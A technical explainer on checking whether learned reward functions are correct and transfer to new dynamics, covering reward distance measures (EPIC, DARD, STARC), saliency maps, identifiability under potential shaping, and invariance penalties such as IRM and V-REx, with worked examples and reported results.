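Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares a learned reward with the true one directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one reward from the other would also count differences that don't affect the best policy. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does potential shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state. EPIC ignores both kinds of difference.

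EPIC first replaces each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. If shaping has raised or lowered the reward for every move out of state s, it has done the same to the average over such moves, so the subtraction cancels it. The other terms do the same for s′ and for any constant. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

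√((1 − ρ) / 2).

This is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites.

The measured distance between two rewards depends heavily on which transitions are used. The two spoon rewards, −|x| and −x, depend only on position, so the distance between them depends only on the correlation between their values. If x is spread evenly from 0 to 10, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. If x is spread evenly from −10 to 10, the correlation is 0 and the distance is about 0.71. Anyone who measured the distance on the training trajectories, where x is never negative, would therefore have approved −x, even though it sends the spoon past the patient's mouth.

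Gleave and colleagues built a reward to show this weakness. It matches the true reward in the maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On transitions from a policy that moves at random, its distance from the true reward was only 0.017, yet policies trained on it scored −30.4. On transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, the distance was 0.397. Tien and colleagues found the same weakness. On the training data, their reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning, it was farther from it (0.164 against 0.130).

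Given suitable transitions, EPIC can reveal problems that retraining misses. Gleave and colleagues give an example of two rewards on a three-by-three grid that lead to the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, one of the rewards makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile. Retraining on the grid without slipping would show no difference between the rewards, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

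They also prove that a small distance limits the loss from training on the wrong reward, even under new dynamics. The loss is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ),

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K depends on how well the chosen transitions cover those that the best policies make. For evenly spread transitions, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. On the nine-square grid with four moves and γ = 0.9, that makes K 324 and the multiplier in front of ‖R‖D as large as 51,840. The bound shows that the loss vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it says little about a distance of 0.05.

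EPIC also has difficulty with learned rewards because it pairs states at random. Some of the resulting transitions are impossible, such as a robot jumping across a room, and a learned reward has no sensible value for them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws the next states from a model of the environment's dynamics. In the paper's version of Reacher, policies trained on a reward fitted directly to numerical labels scored 82.3, and policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored 32.8. Under EPIC, the reward learned from comparisons was slightly closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182 on transitions from random actions). DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, with a distance of 0.064 for the one learned from comparisons and 0.050 for the one fitted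 to labels.

DARD relies on the dynamics staying similar, which limits its use for judging transfer. Wulfe and colleagues also warn that DARD works badly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) developed a family of distances that bound the worst-case loss from above and below for given dynamics. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one of these distances correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. This distance can use the new environment's dynamics if they are known or can be sampled. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) continues this line of work. But checking whether a learned reward is correct with any of these measures requires the true reward or a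 good substitute, which is usually available only in a benchmark.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which inputs affect the learned reward, and making one doesn't require knowing the true reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made these maps by computing how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly, and by blurring parts of an image to see which ones affect the reward.

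In one test, an agent on a grid earned a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal block, which was in one of two corners. The saliency map showed that the learned reward depended mainly on the picture after the move, though the true reward also depends on the picture before it, which shows where the block was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the learned reward was 1 whenever no goal block was visible, because the agent covers the block when it arrives. When they edited the picture to check, the learned reward was close to 1 with the block deleted, though the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 with a second block added, though the agent had reached one of the two.

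This reward still trained good policies in a new environment with two goal blocks. It was about 0 on a block and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a block was the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that made the goal blocks disappear, because the agent would go to that object instead.

A saliency map therefore shows what a reward depends on but not whether that dependence will cause harm. A large change in the reward may have no effect on the best policy, and a small one may reverse it. In Reacher, the weight on joint speed was small, and Tien and colleagues saw its importance only when they also looked at how widely the speed varied during a run. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) suggests converting the reward into a simpler one with the same best policies before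 plotting it, which often makes the reward much easier to read.

### Swapping the suspected feature

A more direct test is to change the suspected feature, keep everything else the same and see whether the reward changes, as in the edited grid pictures. Painting a clean square brown, for example, would show whether the robot's reward depends on colour. The paper on reason-augmented preference feedback swaps colours in this way. For language models, an obvious feature to vary is the length of the answer.

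Michaud and colleagues tried a version of this on two Atari games by removing the score from the screen. In Seaquest the learned reward became much noisier, because it had relied on the score display to detect when the player earned a point. In Breakout it didn't change, because that game's score display updates one step after the reward, too late to be useful. This timing detail would have been hard to guess in advance.

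Even a clear result from a swap doesn't show how much worse a policy will be. In Seaquest with the score displayed, policies trained on the learned reward scored 712, against 1,746 for the true reward, or about 41%. With the display removed, they scored 540 against 934, or about 58%. Removing the display took away the learned reward's main cue but didn't widen the gap. To find out whether a dependence matters, it is still necessary to retrain in an environment where the feature no longer correlates with success at the task.

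A swap also tests only the features that someone already suspected. A search for irrelevant inputs would have missed the main error in Feeding, because the spoon's position belongs in the reward. Someone would have had to put the spoon behind the patient's head to find the error.

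## Can a reward fail to transfer even with perfect data?

Yes, a learned reward can fail in a new environment even if the learner has unlimited demonstrations from a flawless expert and no irrelevant feature correlates with good behaviour. Two different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour under one set of dynamics and different behaviour under another, so a learner that only sees demonstrations under the first can't tell which reward is right. Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when even infinite data can't determine it, and partially identifiable when the data narrow it down without fully determining it.

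### Potential shaping

The main source of this ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent now gains extra reward for entering a state with high potential and loses it on leaving. Over n moves from s₀ to sₙ, the potentials in between cancel, and the additions sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the run goes on forever, the first term shrinks to 0. If the run ends, the first term is 0 because the final state's potential is set to 0 by convention. Either way, −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the best. As Fu and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, and also proved that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy under every possible dynamics.

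Suppose an agent makes a single choice. Going left leads to A, where it collects a reward of 1, and going right leads to B, where it collects nothing. The run then ends. The reward at A comes one step after the choice, so going left is worth γ.

Now set Φ(A) = 1 and every other potential to 0. The shaped reward for going left is 0 + γ − 0 = γ, and the shaped reward at A is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The reward has moved from the state A to the action "left". A learner that scores states and actions can store it in exactly that form, as γ for going left and nothing at A. Then somebody swaps where the two actions lead:

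| Action | True total, original | Learned total, original | True total, swapped | Learned total, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | γ | γ | 0 | γ |
| Right | 0 | 0 | γ | 0 |

The learned reward was faultless in the original environment. In the swapped one it sends the agent to B.

An expert who sometimes chooses the worse action doesn't help us tell the two rewards apart. With γ = 0.9, a maximum-entropy expert goes left 71% of the time under either reward. With a million more demonstrations, we could estimate that percentage more precisely, but both rewards would still fit the data equally well.

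Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains. Choose any value v(s) for each state. If the expert's preference for randomness has a weight of 1, the formula

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

gives the one reward for which the observed policy π is optimal and the states have those values. On the nine-square grid with four moves, a reward consists of 36 numbers. The expert's policy supplies only 27, because the four probabilities in each square must add up to 1. Nine numbers, one per square, are left over.

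### A reward that depends only on the state

AIRL addresses this by learning a reward that depends only on the state. Such a reward can't favor the action of going left, so it can match an expert who goes left 71% of the time only if A is worth exactly 1 more than B. That difference is still correct after the swap.

Fu and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state, and a learned state-only reward makes the same policy optimal. The two rewards must then differ by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. Since neither reward depends on the action, the expected potential of the next state must be the same for every action. If transitions are deterministic, any two states that can be reached in one step from the same state therefore have the same potential. If chains of such pairs connect all states, a condition Fu and colleagues call decomposability,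 then Φ is constant and the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. It then transfers to any dynamics.

In tests on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only reward matched the true one, and new policies trained on it were optimal under a new set of transitions. Policies trained on a reward that also took the action as input did only slightly better than acting at random.

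One of the theorem's weak points is its assumption that the true reward depends only on the state. Many tasks penalize effort or fuel use, which a state-only reward can't express. The restriction can lower performance even without transfer. When Fu and colleagues trained policies on the HalfCheetah running robot, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version 1,839.8, though on a swimming robot the two were nearly level (136.4 and 139.1). *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still states the guarantee only for state-only true rewards.

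The linking requirement can also fail in ordinary environments. Suppose the nine squares are coloured like a chessboard, and the robot has to change squares at every step of a run that never ends. Adding c to the reward of every dark square and subtracting c/γ from every light one doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because it alternates between dark and light and the additions cancel in pairs. But if the robot is then allowed to stand still, it can stay on a dark square and collect an extra c at every step.

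Cao and colleagues found the original condition imprecise. In an environment with only one action, all the states may be linked, but watching the expert reveals nothing about the reward because the expert has no choices. They proved a corrected version, in which linking is necessary and sufficient if actions have deterministic outcomes, or if each state offers enough different actions to control where the agent goes next.

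Even a correct theorem describes only the ideal end point of training. In the retraining experiments by Gleave and colleagues, a state-only AIRL reward failed even in the maze where it was learned. Potential shaping can't have caused that failure, because it would have left the best policy in the original maze unchanged.

### What comparisons leave open

Another option is to collect a different kind of data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue what stays undetermined when each kind is unlimited and the learner's model of the expert is correct:

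| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| A perfectly optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including scale and shaping |
| A maximum-causal-entropy policy | Shaping, and how reward divides among an action's possible outcomes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for transitions no run can reach |
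| Bradley–Terry comparisons of clips of any length | Only rewards for impossible transitions |

The left-or-right example shows why clips are better than whole runs. A whole run to the left totals γ under both rewards, so comparing whole runs can't separate them. A clip that stops on arrival at A, before the agent collects anything there, is worth nothing under the true reward and γ under the learned one. People who judged only what happened in the clip would rate it equal to a clip of going right, which would rule out the learned reward. Real people may prefer the clip that ends at A because they expect the reward that comes next. If so, their answers also reflect future reward and again can't separate the two rewards.

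Inconsistent answers are useful because, under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people disagree shows how much better one clip is than the other, whereas perfectly consistent answers show only which clip is better.

Comparisons of clips still don't constrain the reward for impossible transitions, and a change in the dynamics can make those transitions possible. If the reward takes the next state as input, potential shaping does no harm after the swap, because the shaping term depends on arriving at A, whichever action leads there. But "going left and arriving at B" never happened in training, so the learner can give it any score. Skalse and colleagues prove for demonstrations that, whatever values you choose for the actions whose effects change, some reward fits the training data perfectly and gives exactly those values, on average, under the new dynamics. In practice, the outcome depends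 on how the network extrapolates. The result doesn't apply to rewards that ignore the next state, but shaping can still prevent those from transferring.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare types of feedback when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most when there were five queries of each type, but comparisons narrowed them most when queries were unlimited. Even unlimited feedback in a single environment left some ambiguity about the reward, which they call "structural rather than data-driven".

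### A second set of dynamics

The more direct remedy is to watch an expert with the same goal under different dynamics. In the example, let x be how much more the reward pays for going left than for going right, and y how much more it pays at A than at B. With γ = 0.9, an expert who goes left 71% of the time tells the learner that

x + 0.9y = 0.9.

The true reward (x = 0, y = 1) satisfies this, and so does the wrong one (x = 0.9, y = 0). After the swap, the expert goes *right* 71% of the time, which gives

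x − 0.9y = −0.9.

Only x = 0, y = 1 satisfies both.

Cao and colleagues prove that two such experts determine the reward up to a constant if their environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong reward. A different discount factor can also be enough. An impatient expert cares less about a reward waiting at A but just as much about a bonus for going left, so comparing a patient expert with an impatient one distinguishes the two rewards.

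Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to check the condition by calculating the rank of a matrix. They combined the two environments' transition probabilities into one matrix, with a row for each state and action and two columns for each state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, its number of linearly independent columns, is one less than its total number of columns. The matrix for the nine-square grid has 18 columns, so its rank must be 17. The condition is often easy to meet. It held for all 100 pairs of random environments that they generated, and for a 100-square grid where the agent moved at random 20% of the time in one version and 40% in the other.

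This condition never holds when part of the state changes by itself, like the weather, however many experts there are. A bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to every policy's total, so no behaviour can reveal it. Getting the bonus wrong is harmless for the same reason, as long as the agent can't influence the weather in the new environment either. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask instead whether the known experts determine the best policy in one particular new environment. They do if a further expert there would add no information about the reward. On a windy grid with 400 states, four experts weren't enough to identify the reward, but a policy trained on the reward inferred from them was optimal under a wind pattern that none of them had faced.

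### How different is different enough?

The rank condition is either met or not, and it assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. With finite data, two environments can meet the condition and still be almost useless for learning the reward.

Suppose that instead of swapping the actions, we make each of them go to the wrong place 1% of the time. The second equation becomes x + 0.882y = 0.882, which still has only one solution in common with the first. But the expert would now go left 70.7% of the time under the true reward and 71.1% under the wrong one. Even if we knew the first expert's policy exactly, it would take roughly 60,000 runs to separate these two rates by two standard errors. In the swapped environment, where the rates are 29% and 71%, about five runs would be enough.

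Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give a more surprising example in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An expert wants to be in state 1 rather than state 0. In one environment, it lands in state 0 with probability 75% whatever it does. In the other, the probability is 25%, except that one action in one state raises it very slightly. The environments look different and pass the rank test. But the expert has almost no influence in either, so it acts almost at random, and a reward with the opposite sign explains its behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to leave state 1, that reward encourages it to leave. For the recovered reward to transfer, the effects of the expert's actions have to differ between the first two environments.

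Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank test with principal angles, which measure how much two subspaces differ in direction. Each subspace contains all the changes that shaping can make to the reward under one set of dynamics. Any two of these subspaces share one direction, the addition of a constant, so the first angle is always zero and the second is the one that matters. The two equations for x and y show a simplified version of this. Their lines cross at 84 degrees with the swap but at about 0.6 degrees with the 1% slip, so in the second case a tiny measurement error moves the crossing point a long way.

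Their main theorem bounds the loss under any new dynamics by

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where ε̂ is how far the two experts fall short of optimal under the learned reward, θ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Going from 84 degrees to 0.6 makes the bound more than 10,000 times larger. They also prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to dynamics close to the original, in the sense that even the *largest* principal angle is small. A slightly slippery floor is therefore much less of a threat than swapped actions.

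In a grid experiment, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned rewards from one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, then tested them in a south wind and with the actions rearranged. As predicted, transfer improved as the winds got stronger and the angle grew. But the theorem's bound is much too loose to use for planning. With γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and an entropy weight of 1, one factor alone is e²⁰, or about 485 million. They acknowledge that the constants are large and describe the worst case.

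In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study how quickly the identifiable part of a reward can be learned when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, even if the demonstrations don't cover every state. Earlier error bounds for how well the learned reward explains the expert shrank only as 1/√n. Cutting such a bound to a tenth takes ten times as many demonstrations at the new rate, instead of 100 times as many.

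The new result weights each error by its effect on behaviour in the training environment, so an error with no effect there counts as zero. With one expert in the left-or-right example, the estimate of x + 0.9y quickly becomes accurate, but the demonstrations never determine where on the line the true reward lies. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the dynamics for each new demonstration and get a 1/n rate for transfer across the available dynamics. For other dynamics, some error can remain however much data is collected.

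### Telling the two failures apart

A reward that fails after a change in dynamics may have learned a spurious feature, or it may be a shaped version of the right reward. Three changes to the data help to tell which:

| Cause | More demonstrations from the same source | The same groups of experts in different proportions | An expert under different dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance match in a small dataset | Error shrinks | No consistent change | Helps as extra data |
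| Pooled habits | Error stays | Error changes | Error stays if the habits do |
| Potential shaping | Error stays | Error stays | Error goes if actions have different enough effects |

The three-route example belongs in the second row because the gaps between its learned rewards would disappear if each group had recorded the same number of runs. Shaping couldn't have produced those gaps, because it adds the same total to every equally long route between the same two points.

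When the true reward is known, as in a simulation, a STARC distance provides a more direct check. The distance is zero under the training dynamics if the learned reward differs from the true one only by shaping. If it is zero under those dynamics but large under the new ones, the demonstrations could not have distinguished the two rewards.

Sometimes a spurious feature's weight is also unidentifiable. This was true of colour on the floor where every muddy square was brown. Changing the dynamics would not determine colour's weight, because that requires data from a floor painted differently.

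Whether an invariance penalty could help depends on how the settings differ. Suppose ten experts with different habits all work in the original left-or-right environment. A bonus for going left stands in for the reward at A equally well in all ten settings, so requiring the relation to be the same everywhere doesn't rule it out. If some of the experts work in the swapped environment, the bonus fails that requirement, but it also fails to fit those experts' behaviour, so an ordinary learner that knows both sets of dynamics would reject it without any penalty. An invariance penalty is more promising for pooled habits, because there the ordinary fit goes wrong.

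## What does causal invariance require, and how is it turned into a penalty?

Suppose rain wets a floor, a wet floor makes a robot slip, and a slip dents its casing. We could predict slips from the rain, the wet floor or the dents. A roof over the floor would stop rain from predicting slips, and padding on the casing would stop dents from predicting them. But the robot would still slip on a wet floor as often as before, because neither change affects how a wet floor causes a slip. Causal invariance requires a predictor to use only relations that, like this one, stay the same under such changes.

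Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen built a statistical method on this idea in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015). If we predict a target from all its direct causes, the relation stays the same under any change that doesn't act on the target itself. (New tyres would act on the target, since they change how easily the robot slips.) So if a relation differs between settings, the variables in it can't be the full set of direct causes.

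Invariant causal prediction tries every subset of the candidate variables. For each subset, it fits a regression and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every setting. It reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. With tests at the 5% level, the chance that the list contains no false causes is at least 95%. The method doesn't require knowing what differs between the settings, as long as nothing has acted directly on the target.

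The guarantee makes the method conservative. With only one setting, the empty subset passes, so the method reports no causes. Merging two settings gives each test more data, but the tests can no longer detect a relation that changes between those two. The search also grows quickly, because each added variable doubles the number of subsets. The 19 numbers that described the robot arm in the mug experiments would give 524,288 subsets, and a camera image would give far too many to try.

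### The regression example

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, wanted a version that works with neural networks. They explain the problem with three variables:

X₁ = noise with variance v

Y = X₁ + noise with variance v

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. Let v be 1 in one setting and 4 in the other.

Only the rule that predicts from X₁ alone stays the same in both settings. The best coefficient for a single variable is its covariance with Y divided by its own variance. For X₁ this is v/v, which is always 1. For X₂ it is 2v/(2v + 1), which is 0.67 at v = 1 and 0.89 at v = 4. If we use both variables, the best coefficients for X₁ and X₂ are 0.5 and 0.5 at v = 1, and 0.2 and 0.8 at v = 4.

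Invariant causal prediction would reject even this rule, because its errors have a variance of 1 in one setting and 4 in the other. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) allows the noise to vary and requires only that the best predictor be the same across settings.

The table compares four rules by their mean squared error, here called the loss. The last column gives their loss in a new setting where v is 1 but the noise in X₂ has variance 9.

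| Prediction of Y | Loss at v = 1 | Loss at v = 4 | Loss in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.75 X₂ | 0.69 | 1.06 | 5.19 |
| 0.29 X₁ + 0.71 X₂ (best fit to the pooled data) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 4.67 |
| Always 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

In both training settings, the causal rule fits worse than either rule that uses X₂, so minimizing training loss alone would not select it. In the new setting, the two rules that use X₂ do worse than always predicting 0.

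### IRM as a two-level problem

IRM splits the predictor into two parts. A feature map φ turns the input into features, and a second function w turns the features into a prediction. (This φ has nothing to do with the potential Φ in reward shaping.) If Lₑ is the loss in setting e, the problem is to

minimise Σₑ Lₑ(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to w being the best possible choice for φ in every setting e.

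The problem has two levels because the constraint contains a separate minimisation problem for each setting. In the regression example, a φ that passes on only X₂ fails the constraint, since the best w is 0.67 in one setting and 0.89 in the other. Passing on both variables fails for the same reason. Passing on only X₁ satisfies the constraint with w = 1, and passing on nothing also satisfies it, because the best constant prediction is 0 in both settings. The outer level selects X₁ because its total loss is 5, compared with 10 for passing on nothing.

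For a neural network, every small change to φ would mean solving all the inner problems again. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the two levels with one, in a form called IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [ Lₑ(φ) + λ · (slope of Lₑ(w·φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a number that multiplies it. The slope is the derivative of the loss with respect to w. If the slope isn't zero, scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in that setting.

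For the rule c·X₂, the slope is 2c²(2v + 1) − 4cv. At c = 0.75 it is 0.375 in the first setting and −1.875 in the second, so slightly smaller predictions would reduce the error in the first setting and slightly larger ones would reduce it in the second. Squaring these slopes gives penalties of 0.14 and 3.52. For X₁ with a coefficient of 1, the slope is 2v − 2v, so the penalty is zero in both settings.

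IRMv1 squares each setting's slope before adding them up, so slopes with opposite signs can't cancel. The best fit to the pooled data has slopes of about +0.61 in one setting and −0.61 in the other. These sum to zero, so ordinary training stops there, but IRMv1 adds a penalty of 0.37 for each setting.

### What the relaxation gives up

IRMv1 departs from the original problem in several steps, and most of them lose something.

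Replacing the constraint with a penalty allows a rule to violate it if doing so lowers the loss enough to offset the penalty. In the regression example, the best rule puts a weight of 0.71 on X₂ when λ is 0. The weight falls to about 0.38 at λ = 10, 0.20 at λ = 100 and 0.10 at λ = 1,000, and reaches zero only in the limit as λ goes to infinity.

The penalty measures the slope of the loss with respect to w, instead of the distance from w to each setting's own best w, because that distance can jump. Suppose φ passes on X₁ and a very faint copy of X₂. The best w compensates with a huge coefficient on the faint copy, so the distance grows as X₂ fades and drops only when X₂ is gone, which means gradient descent can't use it to remove X₂. The slope shrinks smoothly as X₂ fades, but a small slope doesn't prove that w is close to the best choice. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant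 Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that a low enough training loss makes the penalty small whichever features the predictor uses.

Fixing w prevents the model from lowering the penalty just by rescaling. If both parts could change, halving φ and doubling w would cut the penalty to a quarter without changing any prediction. Fixing w barely limits the model, because φ can absorb any rescaling.

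Reducing w to a single number has a bigger drawback, because the penalty then detects only errors that rescaling could reduce. Suppose Y averages 5 and a predictor always outputs 0. Adding 5 to its output would reduce the error, but multiplying 0 by any number still gives 0, so the penalty is zero. The ordinary loss term has to rule out such predictors.

For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single number is enough to check whether *some* choice of features and w would satisfy the original constraint, but they have no equivalent guarantee for neural networks. In the regression example, the penalty is zero in both settings for only two rules: X₁ with a coefficient of 1, and the rule that always predicts 0. Even in the linear case, the problem has several separate solutions, so the result can depend on where training starts.

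### Pooling, weight decay and guarding against the worst setting

The unregularised baseline pools the data, so its weight on X₂ depends on the mix of settings. The weight is 0.71 with equal amounts of data from each setting. It moves towards 0.8 with more data from the noisier setting and towards 0.5 with more from the quieter one. As in the three-route example, adding data in the same proportions doesn't change the weight.

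Weight decay, which penalises large coefficients, doesn't use the settings. On the pooled data it shrinks both coefficients, but the one on X₂ stays more than twice the one on X₁ however strong the penalty is. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that such penalties can even favour a spurious feature, because spurious relations are often simpler than the real one.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found a case of this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water and land, mostly matching the bird to its background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary network had 60.0% accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified worst. Strong weight decay lowered this to 21.3% because it stopped the network from memorising the exceptions, and minimising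 the average loss then led to more errors on the rare combinations.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the loss in the worst training group instead of the average loss. Combined with the same strong weight decay, it raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. But Sagawa and colleagues grouped the images by both bird and background, which required knowing already that the background was the spurious feature. Some of the groups also contained only images in which the background didn't match the bird.

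DRO gives no such protection if the spurious feature is useful in every group. In the regression example, the noisier setting always has the higher loss, so DRO fits that setting alone and puts a weight of 0.8 on X₂, more than pooling does. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst setting's loss amounts to minimising some weighted average of the settings' losses. DRO can change how much each setting counts in that average, but in this example minimising any such average means using X₂.

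The same thing happens with images. Colored MNIST is a test in which a network has to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone can predict at most 75% of them. They then coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training setting, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* compares several methods on it:

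| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Pooling, with the colour removed | 73.5% | 73.0% |

These figures come from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which marks some of its results as tuned on the test set, so the margins are probably too large. Even so, DRO clearly kept relying on colour, because colour was the better predictor in both training settings.

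### Risk extrapolation

V-REx, the method which that paper introduced, adds a penalty on the variance of the settings' losses:

Σₑ Lₑ + β · variance of the losses across settings.

Risk extrapolation is based on the idea that differences between the training settings may become larger in use. A network that relies on colour has a higher loss when colour agrees with the label 80% of the time than when it agrees 90% of the time, and its loss would be much higher at 10%. If the loss is the same at 80% and 90%, there is no such trend to extrapolate. DRO covers only mixtures of the training settings, whereas risk extrapolation also covers settings beyond those mixtures.

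V-REx works on the coloured digits partly because the same share of labels is wrong in both settings, so a network that uses only shape has equal losses. In the regression example, the noise in Y varies between settings, so the causal rule has losses of 1 and 4, with a variance of 2.25. Predicting that Y equals X₂ gives a loss of 1 in both settings, so a strong V-REx penalty leads to a rule that relies entirely on the spurious variable. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports this weakness, and finds that V-REx does better than IRM when the distribution of the inputs also shifts. If some groups of experts are less consistent than others, their demonstrations are more like the regression example than the coloured digits.

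### What has to be true of the settings

We have to know which setting each example came from. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't help, because the parts have the same distribution. Splitting by something the target affects can even destroy the relation we want to keep. For example, if we group the robot's runs by whether its casing has a dent, wet floors will predict slips differently in the two groups, because slips cause dents. Peters and colleagues allow splits by any variable that the target doesn't affect, such as the time of day.

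Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, acknowledges in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that there is no general recipe for choosing settings and that the evidence for IRM's superiority over pooling was limited. When nobody has recorded the settings, a method called ZIN tries to infer them from extra information about each example (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*).

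The spurious relation also has to vary between the settings. With v = 1 and v = 4, the causal rule has a lower penalised loss than 0.75 X₂ once λ exceeds about 0.9. If the second setting had v = 1.1, the best coefficients on X₂ in the two settings would be 0.67 and 0.69, and λ would have to exceed about 185 for the causal rule to have a lower penalised loss than 0.68 X₂. If v were 1 in both, 0.67 X₂ would have no penalty.

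*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text classifiers. In one experiment, the researchers inserted words into Amazon book reviews that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one setting and 90% in the other, then reversed the correlation in the test. Pooling got 11.7% of the test labels right and IRMv1 got 67.2%. On ordinary data, IRMv1 was less accurate (75.8% against 81.4%), as we would expect from a method that gives up a useful cue. IRMv1's advantage disappeared when the two settings were identical and tended to grow as they differed more. Only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model was trained, so the results may not carry over to networks whose features are also trained.

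They also found that a stronger penalty can reduce accuracy. When actors' names were the spurious cue in film reviews, raising λ from 10 to 100 made the classifier much less sensitive to misleading names, but its test accuracy fell from 74.5% to 70.4%.

Finally, the causal relation has to be the same in every setting. If Y were X₁ plus noise in one setting and twice X₁ plus noise in the other, the penalty would discourage using X₁ too. For a learned reward, this means the experts must share one goal, which the users in the mug experiments did not.

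## How is the invariance penalty added to inverse reinforcement learning?

Ovinnikov and colleagues keep each group of experts separate and apply the IRMv1 penalty to the reward. The penalty is large if scaling the reward up or down would fit some group's demonstrations better. In maximum-entropy IRL, the penalty reduces to a difference between two averages, so its effect is easy to calculate in a small example.

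### Experts as interventions

In this model, every expert's demonstrations come from the same process, but each expert has a personal preference that changes part of it. For example, one courier might like riding along the river, while another avoids hills. In causal terms, each preference is an intervention, and each expert's demonstrations form one setting.

The probability that a step is optimal, given the state and action, must be the same in every setting. Ovinnikov and colleagues assume that all the experts perform the shared task optimally and that each at least partly optimises the same reward.

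This assumption is hard to reconcile with the theory behind it. Peters and colleagues proved their guarantee only for cases where no intervention acts on the target, which here is the optimality label. Ovinnikov and colleagues describe a preference as a change to the expert's reward function, and in their model the reward affects only the optimality label. If we take this description literally, every preference is an intervention on the target, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

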